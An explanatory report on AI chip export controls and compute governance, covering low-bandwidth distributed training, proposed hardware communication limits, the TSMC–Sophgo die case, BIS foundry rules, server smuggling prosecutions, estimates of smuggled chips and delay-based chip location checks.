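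Different groups can also use different hardware. In a test on two generations of Google's accelerators, the slowest groups were 18% slower than the fastest, but the model did about as well as one trained with all groups waiting for each other. A Chinese company with both Nvidia and Huawei accelerators could in principle combine them this way, though the test mixed only Google chips.

Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a company blog post, reports that this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronization. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for data parallelism.

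Some comparisons are less favourable. Douillard, Rush and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a version of DiLoCo did worse than data parallelism. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues also note in *Communication Efficient LLM Pre-training with SparseLoCo* (2025) that such methods can slightly reduce a model's quality.

### Training over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these runs by computation, which trained a model of the same name on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 groups took part at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. Anyone with suitable hardware could join and earn rewards through a blockchain, and a validator checked whether each group's update improved the model.

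The groups exchanged compressed updates every 30 steps. In each block of 4,096 parameters, a group sent only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. It carried most of the rest over to the next round. This reduced an update from 288 GB at 32 bits per value to about 2 GB.

Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the accelerators were training 94.5% of the time. They assume limits of 110 megabits per second for sending and 500 for receiving. If those limits applied to a whole group, sending a 2 GB update would take more than two minutes, and receiving 19 of them would take about ten. The 70 seconds would be consistent with these limits if each of a group's eight accelerators had its own connection at these speeds.

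The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. It scored 80.6% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, compared with Llama 2's 84.3%. The two models were trained on different data, and Llama 2 on nearly twice as much, so the scores don't isolate the effect of slow links. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares Covenant-72B to a model that users would have liked in 2023 or 2024.

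The table compares it with other runs. The operation counts assume six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Groups | Links between groups | Steps between exchanges | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DiLoCo, 2023 | 150 million | 8 | Not measured | 500 | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | Internet | 100 | 6 × 10²² |
| Google's four-region run, 2026 | 12 billion | Four regions | 2–5 Gbit/s | Not reported | Not reported |
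| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 110 Mbit/s out, 500 in | 30 | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | 3 copies of 16 accelerators | 856 Mbit/s out, 1,322 in (median) | About 10 | 7 × 10²⁰ |

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about seven times as many operations as training Covenant-72B. Leading US companies rarely publish such figures, but the gap can be roughly estimated from the size of their clusters. At 400 teraflops each, 100,000 accelerators would do about 650 times as many operations in 90 days as the Covenant run took. At the 1,060 teraflops that Nvidia's researchers measured on GB300s, they would do about 1,700 times as many. The Nvidia researchers' cluster of 12,288 GB300s could have done the Covenant computation in about 10 hours.

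Much of this gap is due to the number of accelerators, since Covenant's 20 groups needed only 160 in total. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes such community projects from training by large cloud companies across several of their own sites. The cloud companies have far more hardware. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) notes that Microsoft and Google are connecting gigawatt-scale data centres that could train a model together. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but expects developers to build individual sites of several gigawatts first.

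### What each group still needs

DiLoCo helps a company whose accelerators are in different places. It doesn't reduce the amount of computation, so a company that can't buy enough accelerators is still short of them.

Each group also has to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, Covenant-72B needs 1.15 TB, and eight B200s have about 1.5 TB. The compression method stores an extra set of data for each group, so the software swaps this data and the optimizer's data in and out of the accelerators' memory in turn. A 2-trillion-parameter model would need 32 TB, or at least 167 B200s per group. The accelerators in each group divide the model among themselves and exchange data at every step, so they need fast links.

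In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes how the company Macrocosmos tested whether a group can do without those links. The company spread each copy of the model over 16 separate A100s in five US data centres. Each accelerator handled one pipeline stage and compressed its activations 64-fold before sending them on. The system trained at about 65% of the speed of accelerators in one place, not counting the time spent synchronizing the copies.

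The company stopped the run because of the cost, after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of what Covenant-72B processed. The self-reported result shows that a model can train this way for a short time, but it doesn't show that a full run would produce a good model.

### Limiting links outside a fixed group

Scher and Thiergart propose a hardware limit that allows fast links within a small group of chips, for example 128, but only a slow connection to the outside. The aim is to keep the group from taking part efficiently in a larger training run. Their summary doesn't specify how much slower training should become. They expect the limit to require only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access for inspectors.

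Suppose each group has 128 H100s, trains the 70-billion-parameter model from the section on training, and sends data while it trains. At 400 teraflops per accelerator, a group takes 16 seconds to process a batch of 2 million tokens. The table shows what DiLoCo changes under two limits on outgoing data. The lower limit, 0.5 MB/s, is enough for about 100,000 generated tokens per second, and the higher limit is ten times as high, to leave a margin.

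| Method | Data sent per exchange | Time between exchanges | Slowdown at 0.5 MB/s | Slowdown at 5 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 280 GB | 16 seconds | 34,000× | 3,400× |
| DiLoCo, H = 500 | 280 GB | 2.3 hours | 68× | 7× |
| Covenant's compression, H = 30 | 1.9 GB | 8 minutes | 8× | None |

Both limits would make ordinary data parallelism useless, but neither would stop a determined developer with Covenant's software. At 0.5 MB/s, the developer could avoid the slowdown by exchanging updates every 240 steps instead of every 30, though this would probably reduce quality somewhat.

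Limiting incoming data would be more effective, because each Covenant group downloads the updates of all the others. With 20 groups, a limit of 5 MB/s would slow training about 15-fold. A central server could average the updates and send back a compressed result, but Lidin and colleagues did not use one.

Group size may be a greater obstacle than bandwidth. The 128 H100s have enough memory for about 640 billion parameters at 16 bytes each. A larger model would have to be split across several groups, as in Orion-100B. At the example model's hidden size, a group processing 100,000 tokens per second would have to send about 26 MB/s of activations, even with that run's 64-fold compression.

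A developer with 100,000 accelerators would also have to coordinate about 780 groups. Covenant had at most 20, and the original DiLoCo experiments gained little from using more than eight. Smaller fixed groups would make evasion harder, but they would prevent honest customers from running the largest models.

The limit works only if owners can't remove it. Scher and Thiergart describe a tamper-resistant processor beside each accelerator that could control which other chips the accelerator communicates with. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a country could tamper with these devices, secretly make accelerators without them, or stockpile older accelerators. They propose international oversight of production and a register of chips and data centres.

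Distributed training also makes it harder to decide which sites inspectors can ignore. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with, for example, 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, a problem related to the term "linked data centers" in the November 2026 rule. They therefore consider tracking chips from the factory more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

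## The TSMC and Sophgo case: rules for unpackaged chips

Tracking chips from the factory works only if the manufacturer knows what it is making and for whom. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made many logic dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and dies of the same design were found in Huawei's Ascend accelerators. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that presumes nearly every advanced logic die is a controlled AI chip until a company that BIS trusts shows otherwise. In November 2026, BIS reduced the number of ways to rebut that presumption.

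### TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips that others design. It made Huawei's original Ascend 910 until the United States stopped foundries that use US technology from supplying Huawei. TSMC says it ended deliveries to Huawei in September 2020 (Li, *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*).

News broke in October 2024 that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see who made them, had found a TSMC die in Huawei's newer Ascend 910B. PhoneArena's *U.S. will blacklist company whose TSMC chip was discovered* reports that TechInsights told TSMC, which informed the US Commerce Department. TSMC then matched the die to a Sophgo design and suspended shipments to Sophgo. According to Li, TSMC says it received a suspicious order for a chip resembling Huawei's processor and promptly reported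 it. The two accounts are compatible, but they don't establish whether TSMC noticed anything before TechInsights did.

A TSMC die in a Huawei product does not by itself prove a violation, because TSMC supplied Huawei legally before September 2020. The die's match with Sophgo's order is stronger evidence. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm* reports that Sophgo denied any link to Huawei. According to TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine over chip*, two unnamed people told Reuters that Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, which passed it on to TSMC.

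In November 2024 the US government, without waiting for proof of that route, ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced chips, those of 7 nanometres or less, to China (Harrison 2024, *The Chip Blockade Tightens*). In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List, in a group of 14 entries for China and two for Singapore.

A year after the first discovery, TechInsights also found TSMC dies in several Ascend 910C samples, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

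### The number of dies and the possible penalty

The usual estimate, that TSMC made more than 2 million of these dies, comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS attributed it to government officials, who also said that Huawei had all of the dies. CSIS added the words "if true", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote in 2026 of "millions" of dies and called Sophgo a front company for Huawei. The excerpts of his letter in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026) include no source for either claim.

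The estimate of two million dies from TSMC is plausible. Epoch AI puts Huawei's production up to the start of 2026 at 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with one die each, and 610,000 910Cs, with two each. If one in five packages failed, these chips used about 1.9 million dies, so two million would have been enough. But the Chinese manufacturer SMIC also made Ascend dies, so either Huawei had some left over or the estimate is too high.

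In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle a US investigation into its work for Sophgo. The South China Morning Post carried the report as *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine over chip*. *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) noted that the two people did not make clear how or when the case would end. Neither TSMC nor the Commerce Department appears to have announced a settlement by early December 2026.

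A fine can be up to twice the value of the transactions, according to TechSpot. If $1 billion was the maximum, TSMC's sales to Sophgo came to about $500 million, or $250 per die for 2 million dies. In February 2026 the US toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay BIS the maximum in another case, about $252 million, which was twice the value of equipment that its Korean subsidiary had sent or tried to send to SMIC without a licence. Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* calls this the second-highest penalty that BIS had imposed in a case of its own.

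### What a foundry can check

The Ascend die was fast enough to need a licence. The outside estimate for the 910C is 780 teraflops at 16 bits across two dies. Each die would therefore reach 390 teraflops, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 6,240, above the threshold of 4,800. But a foundry cannot determine TPP from a wafer. It knows the manufacturing process and the size of the die, and it relies on the customer for the performance.

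In October 2023, BIS had issued a list of red flags to help foundries. One was a product with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors, which probably needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the thresholds in 3A090, and the red flag did not cover those chips.

A customer can also order a die with slightly fewer than 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a product that exceeds the thresholds. Packaging can add an entire second die, as it does in Huawei's 910C.

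Even a foundry that does the packaging itself may not learn how fast the chip is. The customer's contract may forbid it from analysing the design file, and performance is hard to work out from that file. BIS therefore looked for properties that a manufacturer can verify. The foundry knows which process it used, and it can work with the packaging company to determine how many transistors the finished package contains.

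### The presumption of January 2025

On 16 January 2025, BIS published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Companies had to comply from 31 January. The rule covers logic chips made with a process of 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors. A foundry or packaging company that wants to export such a chip must presume that it falls under 3A090.a and was designed for data centres. The presumption doesn't apply to anyone else in the supply chain or to finished computers.

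The company can overcome the presumption in three ways:

1. A designer that BIS has approved, or that counts as authorized, states the chip's TPP and performance density, and these are below the thresholds.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and confirms that the package has few enough transistors.
3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list packages the chip and confirms the same.

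BIS initially approved 33 chip designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Boeing and Tesla. It also approved 24 packaging companies, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC.

Authorized designers are companies that BIS has not vetted but considers less risky because of where they are. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or an allied country in Country Group A:1 or A:5, and they cannot be located, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. They must also give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter with details of what it sold them.

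The report's vetting form includes questions that suit a case like Sophgo's, such as whether the customer's senior engineers overlap with those of a listed company, whether the order is too large for a firm of its size, and whether the customer is paying more than the market price. A yes is a red flag if the foundry can't resolve the concern.

Authorized status was meant to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, designers were to keep it only if they had applied for approval, and for no more than 180 days after applying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) amended the rule shortly before that date. According to PolicyRisk's *More Time for Techies*, the amendment moved the deadline to 31 December 2026.

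The January 2025 rule broadened the definition of advanced DRAM set in December 2024. The maximum cell size rose to 0.0026 square micrometres, and the minimum density fell to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. DRAM with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die now also counts as advanced. BIS said the earlier figures came from a theoretical model and had missed some of the memory it wanted to cover.

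### Thirty billion transistors, with or without HBM

The limit for the second and third ways is 30 billion transistors, counted across all advanced logic dies in the package. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The text has no figure for 2028, so read literally it would return the limit to 30 billion for that year, which BIS is very unlikely to have intended.

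Transistor count can substitute for speed because every unit that multiplies numbers uses transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800, or 198 TPP per billion transistors. At the same ratio, the Ascend die would need about 32 billion transistors, which is above the new limit but far below the old red flag of 50 billion.

Transistor count is an imperfect substitute for TPP in both directions. At the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors, a chip with 29 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,700, above the 4,800 threshold. BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a chip below the transistor limit is an advanced AI chip. Passing the transistor test removes only the presumption, so a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more still belongs in 3A090.a. Conversely, a large laptop processor can have more than 30 billion transistors but do little matrix multiplication.

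HBM helps distinguish such a processor from an accelerator. Fast accelerators usually need it, while phones and laptops use cheaper memory. A package with many transistors and no HBM is therefore less likely to be an AI chip, and the higher limits leave room for ordinary processors to add transistors. HBM is becoming a less reliable sign, though, since Huawei's Ascend 950PR may not contain any.

To count transistors, the foundry multiplies the area of the die by the highest density its process allows:

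approximated transistor count = transistors per square millimetre × area of the die in square millimetres.

Suppose a 7-nanometre process can fit 90 million transistors into a square millimetre. The table shows how the 2025 text would apply to four packages from a designer without approved or authorized status, if the foundry or an approved company does the packaging.

| Package | Approximated count | Passes in 2026 | Passes in 2027 |
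|---|---|---|---|
| One die of 300 mm², with HBM | 27 billion | Yes | Yes |
| One die of 360 mm², no HBM | 32.4 billion | No | Yes |
| One die of 360 mm², with HBM | 32.4 billion | No | No |
| Two dies of 300 mm², no HBM | 54 billion | No | No |

The first and last packages contain the same die. A foundry that ships this die to an unknown packaging company can't tell which of the two products the die will become, so the foundry can't overcome the presumption by counting transistors. A die of 500 square millimetres would have 45 billion transistors, so it fails today's test but would not have triggered the old red flag.

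Chips rarely reach the maximum transistor density of their process, so the formula often overestimates their transistor count. In borderline cases, the foundry may use standard design software to estimate the count from the design file. If the 360 mm² die had 28 billion transistors, it would pass even with HBM. The estimate requires access to the design file, which some contracts restrict.

The test doesn't help against the HBM smuggling described earlier, because the weak processors in those packages have few transistors and would pass easily.

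### The gap that Moolenaar alleged

The presumption determines only how a foundry must classify a die. For most of the world, the licence requirement for chips in that class, 3A090.a, came from a separate January 2025 rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied to every destination. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule.

The announcement also caused confusion about older controls. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved a licence requirement for companies headquartered in China, in force since November 2023, to another part of the regulations. BIS confirmed only in May 2026 that the requirement still applied.

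Moolenaar argued that foundries faced the same uncertainty. In a letter that the House Select Committee on China made public in August 2026, he warned that a company such as TSMC might believe it could send unpackaged advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks in the foundry rule. Suppose a designer in Malaysia with no known Chinese owner ordered an accelerator die. The foundry would have to classify the die under 3A090.a, but the classification would not stop the shipment if no licence requirement for Malaysia was in force.

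Moolenaar wrote that many companies already assumed the rule still applied, and he wanted to keep others from adopting the weaker reading or using it as a defence later. He did not claim that a foundry had used this gap. His example, Sophgo, fits only partly, because TSMC made Sophgo's dies before the foundry rule existed, and Sophgo is in China, where the licence requirement was never in doubt.

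He proposed that BIS either publish guidance stating that the worldwide requirement still applied to foundries, or formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and add a separate requirement for foundries and packaging companies to section 744.23 of the export regulations.

### The changes of November 2026 and the objections to them

BIS chose the second option in its remote access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the National Law Review (2026), a foundry or packaging company now needs a licence to send a chip covered by 3A090.a to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. For the Malaysian designer's accelerator, the foundry would need a licence even to send the die to a packaging company in Taiwan.

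The rule also stops foundries and approved packaging companies from using the transistor test to clear a chip if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. The National Law Review advises them to recheck both locations for every customer.

These designers now generally have to be approved or authorized. A company with headquarters in China can be neither, so it seems to have no way to overcome the presumption. If so, the 27-billion-transistor package in the table would need no licence for a designer in an unaffected country but would need one for a Chinese designer, even if it was a phone processor. Under the 2025 rule, TSMC could have cleared the same chip by packaging it in Taiwan.

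Chip companies in allied countries are worried about losing business. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean *Electronic Times*, reports concern about the effect on Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms, which had used the approved-packager route to handle orders from designers in other countries quickly. According to the article, the change is meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries.

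Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that companies headquartered in Israel can't be authorized, because Israel is in neither A:1 nor A:5. The law firm expects immediate disruption for those that design chips in 3A090.a, unless BIS has already approved them. Approval takes time, because applicants have to disclose their ownership, any ties to governments or military organisations and the chips they plan to make, and agree to inspections by US officials.

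Hidden ownership remains the main way around the rule. A front company in Taiwan that concealed its Chinese parent could still pass as an authorized designer and give a false TPP for its chip. The foundry might discover the deception through its vetting form, but BIS does not examine such a company in advance unless the company applies for approval.

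## Smuggled servers and the difficulty of tracing chips

Front companies also buy finished servers. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer with sending Nvidia accelerators to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The most detailed public estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, but the true number could be less than half or more than twice that. US rules don't require any means of locating a chip after export, though Congress was close to passing a law on this in December 2026.

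### The Super Micro case

The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro who left its board after the charges, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a former general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route:

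1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro.
2. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan.
3. The servers then went to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia, which had supplied false documents naming itself as the user.
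4. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before they went on to China.

Company-1 bought servers worth about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of them went to China. The only figure they give for these shipments is at least $510 million, for late April to mid-May 2025.

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarizes the indictment, which lists H100, H200 and B200 accelerators. As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it bought.

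The group allegedly filled a rented warehouse with dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones, for an audit in August 2025, and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers before that inspection. Prosecutors did not say in their announcement what first led them to the scheme. Super Micro's compliance staff are the first people known to have had suspicions.

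Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court, so the claims about both men remain allegations. Liaw's trial is now set for March 2027 (MLex, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior managers did not know about the scheme.

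A second case involves a reseller instead of a manufacturer's own staff. On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small computer company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the charges. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that Lui allegedly told manufacturers the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight companies send them on to China.

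One order was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. A packing list shows they went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged accomplice emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. Lui allegedly deceived his suppliers with false paperwork alone, while the Super Micro defendants are accused of weakening the supplier's checks from inside.

### Why the trail goes cold

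A manufacturer usually knows who first bought a server. But that buyer can sell it to a trader in another country, who can sell it again, and the invoices for each sale are held by a different company under a different legal system. If the first buyer named a false end user, the manufacturer's records are wrong from the start.

A serial number may identify a server without showing how it reached China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes how Bloomberg reporters found the serial number of a computer rack in Shanghai in Chinese loan documents, in which a company had offered the rack as collateral. A public warranty database identified it as a GB300 NVL72, with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. Such a rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed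 that these systems were too big to smuggle. Gigabyte declined to identify the first buyer, and the reporters could not establish how the rack had reached China.

US officials can inspect goods after delivery, but BIS has few people for this work. Congress gave it $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year, less than a tenth of the value of Company-1's orders. That budget also had to pay for licensing, rule-writing and controls on every other kind of goods. The bureau had fewer than 600 employees, including about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad.

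Informants could make up for some of this shortage. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would give people who report smuggling 10 to 30% of the resulting fines. For a fine of $252 million, the amount Applied Materials agreed to pay, the reward would be $25 million to $76 million. Buyers, brokers and warehouse workers often know things that an inspector would take months to find out. The bill still needed House approval when the Senate passed it.

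Since 19 November 2026, most exports of advanced chips to Malaysia and Singapore have needed a licence, so officials can examine the buyer before the chips leave. After that, officials still depend on documents, visits and stickers to know where the chips are.

### Estimates of how many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. It measures chips in H100 equivalents, based on 8-bit computing speed, so a newer chip such as the B200 counts as more than one.

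The first method starts with chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100 equivalents in all. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 of these, and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company discussed in the next section, for 111,000. The researchers reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. They then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Their median assumption is that a quarter of diverted chips have been detected, with a range from 10 to 80%. This method gives about 530,000 H100 equivalents.

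The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, the researchers assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer and arrived at about 700,000 chips. A weighted average of the two methods gives 660,000 chips, or roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

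The table compares this with two other estimates, with figures and 90% ranges from the Epoch AI report. CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk is a publication on Chinese technology and policy.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
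| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from CNAS. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

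Estimates of chip smuggling depend most on the share that is detected, which nobody can observe directly. For the same number of known cases, a detection rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%. Averaging the two estimation methods also narrows the range, although the evidence for both probably includes some of the same chips.

Trade statistics are separate evidence of possible smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $31,000 per accelerator, the average implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 100,000 accelerators. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia but doesn't prove it, because some of the servers may have contained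 no controlled chips and customs agencies can classify the same shipment differently.

### B300s on a Chinese network

In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava reported finding 32 of Nvidia's B300 accelerators at internet addresses in China. Lava used DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia program that data-centre operators install to monitor their accelerators. Some operators leave it open to the internet without a password, so anyone can read the model names and unique identifiers of their chips. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* says the chips were in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company.

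The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) adds that Lava found 4,724 Nvidia processors at Chinese addresses, including 374 from the Blackwell generation. Lava warned that an address does not prove where the hardware is, because an operator can route traffic through China from another country, and that the finding did not establish an export violation. The 32 chips would fill only four ordinary servers, and the search could find only servers whose operators had left the program exposed. The search therefore provides evidence that B300s may be in China, but it does not show how many.

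Nvidia did not deny the finding. It told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of controlled products, "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. That percentage excludes smuggling that has not reached a court. Epoch AI's estimate corresponds to about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a much larger share of China's.

### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

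A chip could help prove its location if it contained a secret key that its owner could not copy. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and sends back. The server then checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't prepare the answer in advance.

No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

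greatest distance = (round-trip time − shortest possible signing time) × signal speed ÷ 2.

Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds and signing takes no time. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. In ordinary optical fibre, light travels at about two thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km. The larger figure is safer because the owner might use a faster connection, such as a radio link.

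If the server is in Singapore, a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China, since even Hainan island is more than 1,900 km away, but the chip could still be in Kuala Lumpur rather than Singapore. A server in Taipei is much less useful because the Chinese city of Fuzhou is only about 250 km away, so the reply would have to arrive within about 1.7 milliseconds to rule it out. Several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

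A slow reply reveals little about where a chip is. A reply received in Singapore after 15 milliseconds would show only that the chip was within 2,250 km, a range that includes Hainan, but congestion or an indirect route could easily make a reply from Kuala Lumpur take that long. An owner can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but can make it seem nearer only by extracting the key or otherwise defeating the hardware. If no reply arrives, the chip may be in China, or it may be broken, switched off or still in its box.

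The test also does not show who uses the chip over a network, and it has to be repeated because a chip can be moved the next day. Still, it would have made the deception in the Super Micro case much harder. Inspectors could have asked to see the servers running and run the test on the accelerators inside, and non-working copies with genuine stickers would have failed.

### What Nvidia already offers

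Nvidia has built part of such a system. Its Fleet Intelligence software, which customers install on their servers, sends data about the accelerators to an Nvidia cloud service. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia's tracking software estimates location from this data and from network delays. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that cryptographic proof of the hardware's identity is available for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The software also works with Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, but without that proof.

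On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use the software to show BIS where their chips are during inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 accelerators. That is under 1% of the "tens of millions" that Nvidia says are in service in approved countries. Nvidia did not say what would happen to a company that refused, or exactly how it would verify locations.

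### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require some form of checking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad within a year of enactment. The mechanism would have to let officials reliably verify whether someone has diverted a chip, as far as is practicable with existing techniques. Signed replies would qualify, but so could periodic audits at the customer's site, and the department would choose between them. Sellers would also have to report evidence of tampering and any failure to confirm that a chip was still where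 it should be.

Stronger mechanisms could take much longer, since the department would have up to two years to study them and could take another two to require them. Rehman objects to these deadlines, and also to the word "periodic" because a company that expects inspectors can prepare for them. The dummy servers support the second objection, since the group allegedly set them up before both known inspections.

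By 4 December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for decades.

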